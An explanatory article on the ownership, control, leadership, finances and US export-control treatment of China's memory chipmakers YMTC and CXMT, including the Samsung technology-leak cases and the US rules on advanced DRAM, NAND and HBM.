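# Who leads YMTC and CXMT, China's memory chipmakers under US export controls

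## What are YMTC and CXMT, and who owns them?

Chen Nanxiang leads Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) as chairman of its parent company, and Zhu Yiming leads ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) as chairman, with Cao Kanyu as president. The two companies are China's largest makers of memory chips. YMTC, in Wuhan, makes flash storage. CXMT, in Hefei, makes the working memory that computers, phones and AI systems use while they run. Both companies began in 2016 with large sums of public money and operate under US export controls. They lost a lot of money before a worldwide memory shortage, caused in large part by the building of AI data centres, made them very profitable.

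### DRAM, NAND flash and HBM

CXMT makes dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), a computer's working memory. Nearly all of it is in two standard forms, DDR for servers and computers and LPDDR for phones. Each DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge on a capacitor, with a transistor to let the charge in and out. The charge leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep rewriting it and loses its contents when the power goes off.

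NAND flash keeps its contents without power because each cell traps its charge behind an insulator. It is slower than DRAM but much cheaper per bit, and it is used for storage in solid-state drives and phones. YMTC makes 3D NAND, which stacks the cells in layers to add capacity without making the chip much larger.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM packaged as a stack of chips. The manufacturer makes vertical holes through each DRAM chip, fills them with metal, grinds the chip thin, and bonds eight or twelve chips in a stack on top of a base chip that controls the data going in and out. The stack sits beside the processor and connects to it through a thousand or more data lines, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module. An AI accelerator, a processor for training or running AI models, needs HBM because it can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. A language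 model has to read billions of stored parameters to produce each fragment of text, and the arithmetic units sit idle if those parameters arrive slowly.

Stacking is hard to do well. *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists heat stress, cracked chips, warping and faulty bonds among the ways a stack can fail. HBM made up only 5% of the DRAM shipped worldwide by volume in 2024, against 92% for DDR and LPDDR, and CXMT has so far produced very little HBM.

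### How the companies began

Tsinghua Unigroup, a technology conglomerate that grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, set up YMTC in Wuhan in July 2016 with state funding. Liu (2026), in the South China Morning Post, gives the date as December 2016, which may be when YMTC's parent company was set up. Unigroup borrowed too much, defaulted on its bonds in late 2020 and went through a court-led restructuring. YMTC separated from the group over those years and did not pass to the investors who took over Unigroup in 2022.

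YMTC's parent is CCSH Corporation, which English-language reports also call YMTC Holding. CCSH owns 100% of YMTC and gets more than 90% of its revenue from it, according to 황 (2026), *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진*. CCSH's main shareholders are investment vehicles of Hubei province and the city of Wuhan, and the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"), the central government's chip investment vehicle. Sixteen institutional investors invested in April 2025 at a valuation of about RMB 161.6bn, according to Caixin's *Yangtze Memory’s Parent Restructures to Pave Way for IPO Amid Sanctions Pressures* (2025). In September 2025 the parent became a joint-stock company, a step towards a public listing.

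CXMT's origins are better documented. In 2005 Zhu Yiming founded GigaDevice, a Beijing company that designed a niche type of flash chip but had no DRAM design or factory. In 2016 he and the Hefei city government launched a DRAM venture under the name "506". Wang and colleagues put the city's share of the first phase at RMB 14.4bn of RMB 18bn.

Yet Zhu's founding team owned all the equity in what became CXMT until November 2018. CXMT's 2025 reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, *关于长鑫科技集团股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市预先审阅申请文件的问询函的回复*, helps explain how both can be true. A city company, Changxin Jicheng, built the plant and provided loans or guarantees, while the founders' company did only research. The city then took over the founders' company and moved the buildings into it.

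CXMT's founding year depends on which company one means. The company that now trades in Shanghai was founded on 13 June 2016, according to its listing announcement, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026). The Wire China's profile of the group gives 2017, probably because English-language writers use "ChangXin Memory Technologies" for the whole group. Strictly, that name belongs to a separate company, which owned the 2016 company for most of 2018 and later became its subsidiary.

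CXMT's technology came from Qimonda, a DRAM maker that the German chip company Infineon had spun off and that went bankrupt in January 2009. In 2015 Polaris Innovations, a subsidiary of a Canadian patent-licensing firm, bought about 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications from Infineon for about €30m. Polaris licensed a large set of DRAM patents to CXMT in December 2019. CXMT's leaders have also spoken of about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda technical documents.

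The most valuable item was a cell design called the buried wordline, which places the transistor's gate in a trench in the silicon instead of across the surface. This reduces leakage and shrinks the cell from eight units of area to six, where a unit is the square of the smallest feature the factory can print. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three dominant DRAM makers, use the same basic architecture.

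Patents expire, however, and engineers can't learn from documents how to raise a factory's yield, the share of its chips that work. Wang and colleagues give more weight to the people CXMT hired, especially Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had run technology development at Qimonda and knew which of its design choices to keep. Some of the hiring is contentious, and South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT. The inheritance from Qimonda seems to explain CXMT's start well but its move to later generations of DRAM poorly.

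### The shareholders of CXMT

CXMT had 60 shareholders just before its July 2026 share offering. The table lists the main ones and their stakes before and after the offering. The post-offering figures exclude an option to sell extra shares, which would dilute the stakes slightly further if used.

| Shareholder | Who stands behind it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qinghui Jidian | Partnership of Zhu's firm, Hefei city and a Hefei development zone | 21.67% | 19.50% |
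| Changxin Jicheng | Hefei city | 11.71% | 10.54% |
| Two smaller vehicles | Hefei city | 1.56% | 1.40% |
| Big Fund, second phase | Central government | 8.73% | 7.86% |
| Hefei Jixin | CXMT's employees, including Zhu | 8.37% | 7.53% |
| Anhui Investment Group | Anhui province | 7.91% | 7.12% |
| Alibaba (two companies) | Private | 4.97% | 4.48% |
| GigaDevice | Chip designer that Zhu founded and chairs | 1.80% | 1.62% |

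Alibaba's cloud business, which is also a customer, bought more shares in the offering. The phone maker Xiaomi did too, according to China Daily's *Chinese chipmaker sets Shanghai IPO price* (2026).

The argument about who controls CXMT depends on who controls Qinghui Jidian, a partnership funded almost entirely with public money. The development zone's company holds 51.09% of it and the city's company 48.90%. Zhu's firm holds only 0.01% but runs the partnership as its general partner. It alone decides how Qinghui Jidian votes on ordinary shareholder resolutions, including the election of directors. All three partners must agree on matters that need a two-thirds majority at CXMT, such as mergers, new capital and changes to the articles. If they cannot agree, the partner with the largest share prevails, which in practice means the development zone.

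### Control of the factories

CXMT controls the companies that own its plants, despite holding less than a third of each. It owns 30.68% of Changxin Xinqiao, in Hefei, and 31.72% of Changxin Jidian, in Beijing. Other shareholders have signed agreements to vote with CXMT, adding 42.33% of the votes at Xinqiao and 43.60% at Jidian, for totals of 73.01% and 75.32%. CXMT can therefore include both companies in full in its accounts, although most of their profit belongs to other shareholders.

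In 2025 the group earned RMB 7.14bn, but only RMB 1.87bn of that belonged to CXMT's own shareholders, so Wang and colleagues warn that the headline figure overstates their earnings about fourfold. The shareholders' share was larger in the first quarter of 2026. Caixin's *Big Questions Loom as China’s Memory Chipmakers Prepare Blockbuster IPOs* (2026) reports that the group earned about RMB 33bn that quarter, of which RMB 24.8bn belonged to CXMT's shareholders. The voting agreements have no end date, but CXMT lists their possible failure as a risk because it would lose its majority in both factory companies without them.

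### Does anyone control CXMT?

Chinese securities law defines a company's "actual controller" as whoever can direct it in practice, regardless of registered shareholdings. CXMT says it has none. Wang and colleagues think the voting agreements and the state's holdings cast doubt on this claim, and they suspect CXMT designed the arrangement with export controls and foreign investors in mind.

The Shanghai exchange also had doubts and made control the first item in its questions of November 2025. Under the applicable rule, regulators start from the company's own view, which its shareholders must confirm. But where ownership is scattered and one shareholder controls 30%, they presume that this shareholder is in control unless there is evidence to the contrary. Hefei city holds 13.27% of the votes in its own name. If Qinghui Jidian's votes were also counted as the city's, the total would be 34.94%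 before the offering and about 31.4% after it, so the claim depends on counting them separately.

CXMT gives several reasons for doing so. The city and the development zone answer to different state-asset offices, and neither office supervises the other's companies. At a board meeting in May 2023, the city's nominee voted against extra borrowing by the Beijing factory company, while Zhu's nominee voted for it. In November 2025, both state-asset offices declared in writing that they would not seek control. No shareholder can choose most of the eleven board members. Four are independent and one represents the staff. The Big Fund nominates two, and Zhu's firm, Hefei city, Anhui province and the employees' vehicle nominate one each.

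The city's oversight of CXMT also loosened in 2020. While the city owned the company outright, CXMT's finance staff reported their spending to the city's companies every week, and large financings needed the city's approval. Both practices ended when Qinghui Jidian took its stake that November. CXMT explains the partnership by saying that it gave the company more freedom to raise money and that incoming investors wanted the founder tied to the company.

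The state's shareholdings support SemiAnalysis's case better than the voting agreements do. The agreements show that CXMT controls its factories, which nobody disputes, and they give CXMT the state investors' votes, not the reverse. They do show that the state bodies will coordinate when it suits them, since one party to the Hefei agreement is Hefei Industry Investment, which owns Changxin Jicheng. Hefei city, the Big Fund and Anhui together voted 29.9% in their own names before the offering and 26.9% after it. Including Qinghui Jidian raises those figures to 51.6% and 46.4%, before counting the smaller stakes of state banks and insurers. On any reading, public bodies account for about half the ownership.

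Zhu probably has more say over routine matters, including who sits on CXMT's board, than any single state investor. He decides Qinghui Jidian's ordinary votes, chairs GigaDevice, and holds about 30% of the employees' shareholding vehicle. CXMT acknowledges that he has influence over the vehicle but says he cannot carry a vote there alone. The three shareholders together held 31.8% of CXMT before the offering and 28.7% after it, although Zhu's personal economic interest in the company is only about 2.6%.

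CXMT's statement is therefore defensible in a narrow legal sense, because no single body can direct the company on every kind of decision, but it is poor evidence of distance from the state. The development zone has the final say on the largest shareholder's most serious decisions, and a pledge not to seek control is easy to keep while the owners agree on the company's purpose.

### Profits and share offerings

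CXMT's losses attributable to its shareholders were RMB 16.3bn in 2023 and RMB 7.1bn in 2024. It made its first annual profit in 2025, RMB 1.87bn on revenue of RMB 61.8bn, though it had forecast another loss as late as December. It still had RMB 36.7bn of accumulated losses at the end of that year. Prices then rose sharply, and revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was RMB 50.8bn, more than eight times that of a year earlier. *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储* (王, 2026) reported that the company forecast a profit of RMB 50bn to 57bn for the first half of 2026.

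Most of this came from higher prices rather than from selling more chips. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT shipped 11% more memory, measured in bits, in the first quarter than in the quarter before, while its average price rose by about 57%. DRAM prices have always been cyclical. Between 2015 and 2025 they peaked at $7.89 a gigabyte, and in the first half of 2023 they fell to $1.78. CXMT warns investors that its 2026 results may not last.

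CXMT's shares began trading on 27 July 2026 on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for science and technology companies. The company had planned to spend RMB 29.5bn from the offering. At RMB 8.66 a share, it raised RMB 57.9bn, or up to RMB 66.6bn including the option to sell extra shares. The price valued the company at about RMB 579bn.

YMTC's parent, CCSH, recovered a year earlier. It lost RMB 19.2bn in 2023, then earned RMB 6.8bn in 2024 and RMB 14.2bn in 2025, according to prospectus figures reported in *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge* (Nordqvist, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026 alone, it earned RMB 33.4bn on revenue of RMB 47.0bn. Higher prices were again the main cause, as YMTC's average selling price that quarter was 173% above its 2025 average.

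On 21 August 2026 the Shanghai exchange accepted CCSH's application to raise RMB 33bn ($4.9bn) on the STAR Market. CCSH plans to spend RMB 20.8bn of it on upgrading production lines and RMB 12.2bn on research. It would sell 10% to 12% of the enlarged company, which Caixin (2026) calculated would value it at up to RMB 330bn. That is only about ten times one quarter's profit, and CXMT raised roughly double its planned sum, so the final price could be a good deal higher. CCSH earned about as much in one exceptional quarter as it now wants to raise, but it may still need outside money, because it spent RMB 96.4bn on plant and other long-term assets between the start of 2023 and March 2026. That is more than twice what it earned over the same period, even including that quarter. Acceptance only starts the exchange's review, as Nordqvist points out, and in August 2026 CCSH had yet to disclose an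 offer price or a timetable.

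## Who has chaired and run the two companies since 2016?

YMTC replaced both its chairman and its chief executive in 2022, and Chen Nanxiang has held the top post since then. Zhu Yiming has led CXMT since July 2018. He gave up the chief executive's job in April 2023 but remains chairman. Titles at both groups are easy to confuse because each group has a parent company and an operating company, and one person may hold different posts in the two.

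### YMTC's chairmen and chief executives

| Office | Holder | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman, YMTC | Zhao Weiguo | 2016 | By autumn 2022 |
| Executive chairman, YMTC | Chen Nanxiang | May 2022 | Autumn 2022 |
| Chairman, YMTC | Chen Nanxiang | Autumn 2022 | In office in October 2025 |
| Chief executive, YMTC | Simon Yang | 2016 | Autumn 2022 |
| Acting chief executive, YMTC | Chen Nanxiang | Autumn 2022 | In office in October 2025 |
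| Deputy chairman, YMTC | Simon Yang | Autumn 2022 | Unclear |
| Chairman, CCSH (the parent) | Chen Nanxiang | 25 September 2025 | Term ends by September 2028 |

Zhao Weiguo, the chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, also chaired YMTC in its early years. China's anti-corruption agency announced its findings against him in March 2023. In May 2025 a court in Jilin province convicted him of embezzlement and other offences and sentenced him to death with a two-year reprieve. Chinese courts normally commute such sentences to life in prison.

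Simon Yang (Yang Shining) ran YMTC from its founding. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's top memory chip maker YMTC replaces CEO*, he studied in the United States and worked at Intel and GlobalFoundries for more than a decade. In 2001 he helped found SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. He became its chief operating officer in 2010 and resigned a year later. In January 2013 he took over Wuhan Xinxin, a chipmaker that Unigroup bought in 2016 and used as the basis for YMTC. Wuhan Xinxin is still a separate company under the same parent.

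Chen came from China Resources, a state-owned conglomerate, where he had spent 18 years and run chip design and manufacturing companies in Wuxi. He joined Unigroup in the summer of 2021 and became YMTC's executive chairman in May 2022, according to JW Insights' *People in the news*. Yuan's *China Semiconductor Industry Association elects Chen Nanxiang as its new director* reports that he had earlier taught at Peking University and then worked abroad for more than ten years, at two German research institutes and the US chipmaker Supertex.

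When Yang stepped down in autumn 2022, Chen became chairman and acting chief executive. Three years later, Li still described him as acting chief executive in *China's semiconductor reckoning*. By then Chen also chaired the parent company. Its first board as a joint-stock company chose him on 25 September 2025, according to Caixin. Chinese law limits a board's term to three years, hence the 2028 date in the table. It is unclear whether YMTC has appointed a permanent chief executive or general manager since October 2025.

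### Why Simon Yang stepped down

Little is on record about why Yang left. The South China Morning Post cited IC Rank, a Chinese industry site, for the news of his departure and the Taiwanese site Tech News for the explanation, "personal reasons". YMTC did not respond to the newspaper.

Everything else is inferred from the timing. Yang stepped down days before the US government announced its October 2022 chip controls. US lawmakers were already pressing for sanctions on YMTC, and pressed harder after news that Apple might use the company's flash memory in iPhones. That pressure may have contributed to Yang's departure. But YMTC had made Chen executive chairman several months earlier, which looks more like a planned handover than an emergency.

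A second theory is that Yang left because of a rule in those controls that limits the help US citizens and permanent residents can give advanced chip factories in China. This seems less likely than the planned handover, though the evidence for the handover is also circumstantial. Yang's American education and career don't show that he was a citizen or permanent resident, and the US government had not yet published the rule when he left. Becoming deputy chairman also wouldn't have solved the problem if he kept helping to run the factory. It is unclear whether he is still deputy chairman.

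### CXMT's chairmen and chief executives

In this table "parent" means the company that trades in Shanghai, and "operating company" means its subsidiary ChangXin Memory Technologies.

| Office | Holder | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, Hefei project | David N.K. Wang | By 2017 | July 2018 |
| General manager, operating company | Zhao Lun | November 2017 | October 2022 |
| Director, then chairman and chief executive, operating company | Zhu Yiming | July 2018 | April 2023 |
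| Chief executive, parent | Zhu Yiming | May 2020 | April 2023 |
| Chairman, parent | Zhu Yiming | February 2021 | Term ends 15 June 2029 |
| Chief executive, later president, parent | Cao Kanyu | April 2023 | Term ends 15 June 2029 |
| General manager, parent | Zhao Lun | October 2022 | Term ends 15 June 2029 |

David N.K. Wang, a former chief executive of SMIC, ran the Hefei project in its first years. He and Yang were both top executives at SMIC until they left in 2011, so former SMIC executives first ran both of China's large memory projects.

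Zhu took over in July 2018, when he stepped down as general manager of GigaDevice. According to TrendForce's *CXMT IPO Could Raise Up to RMB 66.6B* (2026), he grew up in Jiangsu province, studied physics at Tsinghua University and electronic engineering at Stony Brook in New York, then worked for two American technology companies. He became the parent's chairman in February 2021, three months after Qinghui Jidian, the partnership his firm runs, took its stake in CXMT.

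In April 2023 Zhu handed the chief executive's job to Cao. In its draft prospectus of December 2025, CXMT records the change without giving a specific reason, but attributes management changes in that period generally to shareholders changing their nominees, improvements in governance and new legal requirements. Preparation for a listing is a plausible motive, because CXMT became a joint-stock company two months later.

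The same eleven directors and eight senior executives began new three-year terms on 16 June 2026, six weeks before the shares started trading. One of the directors, Wei Jun, is a vice-president of the Big Fund, a major state shareholder in both companies. In December 2025 he also sat on the boards of YMTC and its parent.

### The president and the general manager

At CXMT, Cao is president and Zhao Lun is general manager, though most companies use the two titles for the same job. Chinese company law provides for a manager, whom the board appoints, and leaves companies to define the title of president. Zhao is also CXMT's legal representative, who acts in the company's name and whose signature binds it. The law reserves that role for a director or the manager, and since Zhao left the board in August 2025, he has qualified only because he is general manager.

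How the two men divide the daily work is less clear, but Cao's career suggests that he oversees the technology. He was born in 1971 and has a doctorate from Berkeley. He founded two chip companies in Beijing and ran a flash memory business before joining CXMT in November 2017. There he led product development and then process development, and he also ran the Beijing factory company. CXMT credits him with setting its research strategy and leading the work on its third and fourth generations of manufacturing technology.

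Zhao, born in 1953, started his career in the research institutes of China's former telecommunications ministry. From 2002 to 2012 he was general manager and then vice-chairman of Datang Microelectronics. He joined CXMT in the same month as Cao and spent five years as general manager of the operating company.

Cao is probably the more powerful of the two. Unlike Zhao, he sits on the board, and his indirect stake before the offering was 0.35% of the company, about 17 times Zhao's. Judging by their backgrounds, Cao probably sets technical and commercial direction while Zhao carries the statutory duties and oversees administration. CXMT also has a co-president, Zhang Yu, who joined in September 2024 after twenty years at the display maker BOE.

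### Zhu's two chairmanships

Zhu chairs both CXMT and GigaDevice, which he founded in 2005. The Wire China says he became GigaDevice's chairman in 2018, but CXMT says he has held the post since April 2005. He stepped down as GigaDevice's general manager in 2018.

CXMT says GigaDevice was one of its main customers from 2022 to mid-2025, and the only one of them with ties to CXMT's directors, executives or large shareholders. CXMT's five largest customers accounted for 60% of its main revenue in the first half of 2025.

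This gives Zhu a conflict of interest, because a low price helps GigaDevice at CXMT's expense. He owned 6.85% of GigaDevice in December 2025 and about 4.9% by June 2026, judging by the indirect stake in CXMT that CXMT says he holds through GigaDevice. His total interest in CXMT before the offering was 2.64%. If CXMT undercharged GigaDevice by RMB 100, Zhu would gain about RMB 5 through GigaDevice and lose less than RMB 3 through CXMT. This small incentive is not evidence that GigaDevice gets favourable prices.

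CXMT also describes GigaDevice as a company that Zhu controls, though he holds only 6.85% of it. Yet it says that nobody controls CXMT, where the three shareholders connected with him held 31.8% before the offering. The difference is defensible because state bodies also own large blocks of CXMT. But given how it treats GigaDevice, CXMT can't rely on small shareholdings to rule out control.

### Zhu's pay and his Singapore residency

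In 2018 Zhu reportedly pledged to take no salary from CXMT until it made a profit (Liu, 2026, *Meet CXMT's Zhu Yiming*). The company confirmed in December 2025 that he was drawing no salary. TrendForce dates the first profit to the first quarter of 2026, but CXMT's accounts show one for 2025. CXMT has met the condition by either account, but it is unclear whether Zhu has started to take a salary.

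He went without a salary, but CXMT granted him 1.54 billion shares under an employee share plan that began in June 2023. The shares would have cost him about RMB 166m at the plan's price of RMB 0.108 each, and were worth about RMB 13.3bn at the offering price of RMB 8.66. The salary he gave up was therefore very small compared with what he stood to gain if the company succeeded.

Zhu has promised to give half of these shares, or the proceeds from selling them, to CXMT's employees. They would have been worth about RMB 6.65bn at the offering price. CXMT says he plans to distribute the first half of the promised shares within five calendar years of the listing's third anniversary, and the rest within ten. Employees may have to pay for their shares. Zhu would keep only enough of the money to cover his purchase, tax and financing costs, and CXMT would receive the rest.

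Zhu is a Chinese citizen with permanent residency in Singapore. Joseph Chen (2026) treats his residency arrangements as an open question in *CXMT IPO filing reveals Micron and Samsung alumni*, an article in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. The reason is probably business, since Zhu is a director of GigaDevice's Singapore subsidiary and of another company registered there. His Singapore residency has no bearing on the US rule about American citizens and residents.

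### Managers from Micron and Samsung

Several of CXMT's senior people learned the business at the companies it now competes with. The main ones in its filings are:

| Name | Job at CXMT | Earlier employer | Joined CXMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Hongwen | Senior vice-president | Micron, Shanghai, 2003–2017 | March 2017 |
| Wang Dan | Research and development director | Samsung, South Korea, 2010–2018 | January 2019 |
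| Zhu Wenju | Executive vice-president | Micron, China and South-East Asia, 2011–2021 | December 2021 |
| Tan Teck Hong | Vice-president, factory operations | Micron, Singapore, 2005–2022 | June 2022 |

Li, Wang and Tan are three of the five people CXMT names as its core technical staff. Li built the chip design team and helped bring the first test chip into production. Wang set up the group that develops the transistors and other basic devices. Tan ran manufacturing, taking the first and third generations of CXMT's technology into mass production and raising yields on the fourth. CXMT could not get this kind of experience from Qimonda's patents and documents.

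More of these managers came from Micron than from Samsung, although the criminal cases have drawn attention to Samsung. Going by the draft prospectus, none of CXMT's directors, senior executives or core technical staff is a US citizen or permanent resident. Tan is Singaporean, and Wang is a Chinese citizen with permanent residency in South Korea. The US rule on American citizens and residents therefore doesn't apply to the people at the top of the company, though it could still affect suppliers and more junior staff.

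### The South Korean technology-leak cases

South Korean prosecutors have brought cases against people they say took Samsung's DRAM technology to CXMT. In February 2025 the Seoul Central District Court found a former Samsung manager guilty of leaking manufacturing technology to CXMT and sentenced him to seven years in prison. This first-instance ruling was open to appeal.

In December 2025 prosecutors in Seoul charged ten people, including former Samsung employees, with leaking DRAM process technology to the company. These are prosecutors' allegations, so they deserve less weight than the court's findings in the earlier case.

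Neither case is evidence against the managers in the table, whose previous jobs CXMT itself discloses. Engineers may change employers and use their general skills, but may not take confidential process recipes with them. The 2025 conviction does weaken CXMT's claim that its core processes came from its own research. But no one can tell from the conviction how much of CXMT's progress came from leaked material rather than from Qimonda's designs, experienced recruits and its own work.

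### What Chen and Zhu have said in public

Zhu's oldest and best-known view of the industry dates from more than twenty years ago, when he was an engineer in Silicon Valley looking for money. He told an early investor by email that Japan had taken over memory production from the United States, and South Korea from Japan, and argued that it was now China's turn. Liu found the emails in a Tsinghua University alumni publication. They are a founder's pitch, but they show that Zhu saw a commercial opening in memory long before US export controls made it a national priority.

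Chen speaks more often about policy, partly because he heads the China Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main trade body, which elected him in October 2023. Yuan notes that Chen was also on the advisory committee of the Big Fund, one of the main shareholders in YMTC's parent. He therefore speaks for an industry and a company that both depend on state support, and his own opinions are hard to separate from those roles.

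In June 2023, six months after the US government put YMTC on its trade blacklist, Chen told a conference in Shanghai that the "destruction of globalization" was causing the industry's deep uncertainty. He agreed with Morris Chang, the founder of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, that globalization in chips was dead, and he doubted the forecast that worldwide chip sales would reach $1 trillion by 2030. The Taipei Times reports that he also appealed to the equipment makers in the audience. He said YMTC could no longer get parts for machines it had bought legally, and that fair rules would let it sell the machines back.

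Chen was more optimistic in a later interview with CGTN, the English-language channel of Chinese state television. Pan's *CEO of chip maker YMTC says China to see ‘explosive’ semiconductor growth* reports that he predicted explosive growth in the Chinese chip industry within three to five years. Chen argued that packaging, the work of connecting and enclosing finished chips, might soon matter more than making the chips. He also wanted companies and their markets to lead innovation, for which China had previously relied on universities and research institutes.

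The argument about packaging is partly convincing, because AI processors need packaging to connect them to stacks of memory, and it depends less on the most advanced chip-printing machines, which China has trouble buying. But a stack still needs good DRAM chips, so packaging can't fully make up for weak manufacturing. The boom in Chinese memory revenue in 2026 doesn't confirm his prediction, because it came mainly from higher prices.

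In 2023 Chen asked foreign suppliers for fairer treatment. By October 2025, Li reports, he was calling on China to speed up work on a self-reliant supply chain as the government prepared its next five-year plan. He wanted Chinese companies to replace the foreign suppliers, which would also help YMTC get the equipment and parts that US rules deny it.

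## What do US rules deny each company?

US rules cut YMTC off from most American technology but let CXMT buy a good deal of it. The Commerce Department put YMTC on its Entity List in December 2022, and suppliers have since needed a licence to send it anything that US export law covers. CXMT does not appear to have been on that list at any time up to December 2026. Both companies face the same controls on equipment for advanced memory factories. The Defense Department has also named both as Chinese military companies, which affects their dealings with the US government but does not ban exports to them.

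### Equipment for advanced memory

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the equipment controls took effect on 7 October 2022. Suppliers need a licence to send US goods to a Chinese factory if they know it makes chips beyond certain limits, and the bureau normally refuses licences for Chinese-owned factories. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) lists the memory limits as NAND flash with 128 layers or more and DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. The half-pitch is half the distance from one line on the chip to the next.

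YMTC had announced a 128-layer chip in 2020, so the flash limit covered its newest products from the start. CXMT was working close to 18 nanometres, so the exact definition of advanced DRAM could determine whether the rules covered its chips. The bureau has changed that definition twice. A chip now counts as advanced if it meets any of the tests in the last row.

| Rule | DRAM that counts as advanced |
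|---|---|
| October 2022 | Half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less |
| December 2024 | Cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres, or more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre |
| January 2025 | Cell area below 0.0026 square micrometres, or more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 vertical connections through each chip |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains the first change. Factories could fit in much more memory without reducing the half-pitch by making the cells more compact or stacking the chips, and the old definition did not cover HBM. The bureau said it wanted to prevent workarounds, not to change the current effect of the controls.

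A DRAM cell like CXMT's has an area of six times the half-pitch squared. At a half-pitch of 18 nanometres, that is 1,944 square nanometres, almost exactly the December 2024 limit of 0.0019 square micrometres (1,900 square nanometres).

Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) sets out the January 2025 figures, which tightened the controls. By the same calculation, a cell of 0.0026 square micrometres has a half-pitch of about 21 nanometres, so the controls now cover factories making older, coarser DRAM. The test for vertical connections targets the chips inside HBM stacks.

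The limits apply to each factory building, not to the whole company. This matters most to CXMT, because YMTC needs licences for US goods wherever it uses them. A CXMT building that makes only older DRAM can still receive many US tools. But if it is physically connected to a building that makes advanced chips, the bureau treats the two as a single facility unless the exporter can show otherwise. The bureau also tells suppliers to be suspicious when a factory that supposedly makes older chips orders tools designed for advanced ones.

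### Foreign-made tools

The December 2024 rule extended US control to many chipmaking tools made outside the United States. It covers tools made with US technology and tools containing a chip made in a factory with US equipment. The bureau thinks US equipment is so common in chip factories that suppliers should presume the rule covers any tool containing a chip.

The US rules include a large exemption for countries with their own export controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. Two of the most important equipment makers are based there, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. Japanese and Dutch rules therefore mostly determine what the two companies can ship to CXMT from their home countries. South Korea was not among the exempt countries.

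### The rule on US persons

Since 12 October 2022, "US persons" have needed a licence to help develop or make chips at China's advanced factories. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. The restriction applies even if the equipment is not American, so an American engineer needs a licence to service a Japanese machine on an advanced Chinese production line.

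US equipment makers, including KLA and Lam Research, began withdrawing their staff from YMTC's factory within days of the US rules. The machines need regular adjustment and replacement parts, so losing service can hurt a factory even if it keeps every tool it has bought.

### YMTC and the Entity List

On 7 October 2022 the bureau also put YMTC on its Unverified List, which names foreign companies whose use of US goods it could not check. Suppliers can still sell to these companies, but they lose some licensing exemptions and must get a written statement from the buyer. A company comes off the list when its government allows a check that confirms the company is genuine. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) removed 25 Chinese companies from its restricted lists this way in December 2022.

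The US added YMTC to the Entity List on 16 December. Its suppliers now need a licence to sell it any US goods, and *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector* (Alper, 2022) describes such a licence as difficult to obtain.

The US said it added YMTC to the Entity List because of the risk that YMTC would pass goods on to companies already on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* names two of them, the telecoms company Huawei and the surveillance camera maker Hikvision. The bureau did not find that YMTC had already supplied them illegally, and its decision did not depend on YMTC's state ownership. The same entry covers YMTC's Japanese subsidiary and Hefei Core Storage Electronic, which shares CXMT's home city but is not part of CXMT.

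### Why CXMT was left off

In December 2024 the bureau added about 140 organisations to its list, most of them in China's chip industry, and imposed its controls on HBM. It did not list CXMT, although CXMT was the Chinese company best placed to make HBM.

Press reports at the time attributed this partly to objections from Japan, whose equipment makers sold a lot to CXMT. In May 2025 the Trump administration reportedly prepared to list the company, but some officials wanted to wait because they feared upsetting trade talks with China. Both explanations are plausible but come from unnamed officials.

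### The Pentagon's list and federal purchases

Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Defense Department to publish a list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The department named YMTC in January 2024 and CXMT in January 2025. Since 30 June 2026 it has not been allowed to sign contracts with companies on the list. From 30 June 2027 it may not buy their goods through other suppliers either, but that ban exempts components, which memory chips usually are.

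In February 2026 the department posted a revised list that, according to press reports, dropped both YMTC and CXMT. It withdrew the revision the same day, and six months later CXMT was still trying to get off the list. YMTC is probably still on it too, since the revision treated the two companies alike, but its status after the 2026 revisions is less clear.

CXMT sued the Pentagon in a federal court in Washington on 28 August 2026. Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer, thinks the case will test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or state-asset regulator are enough to make a company military-linked (*CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon*, 2026). He also sees recent rulings involving other Chinese companies, including the drone maker DJI, as signs that judges will examine the government's evidence. YMTC reportedly filed a similar suit in December 2025.

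CXMT has a commercial reason to sue now. Wang (2026), in *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs*, links the lawsuit to the company's hopes of using the worldwide memory shortage to expand abroad. The listing does not stop private companies from buying CXMT's chips, but it may well deter some.

Section 5949 of the defence act that Congress passed in December 2022 separately bars US federal agencies from buying electronic products that contain chips from YMTC, CXMT or the contract chipmaker SMIC. The ban starts on 23 December 2027, and agencies can keep using equipment they already have. It could also affect sales to other customers, because a computer maker that sells to federal agencies may find it simpler to avoid these chips in all its products.

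### The controls on HBM

The December 2024 rule also restricted exports of HBM to China, and companies had to comply from 31 December. The restriction covers any stack that can move more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package.

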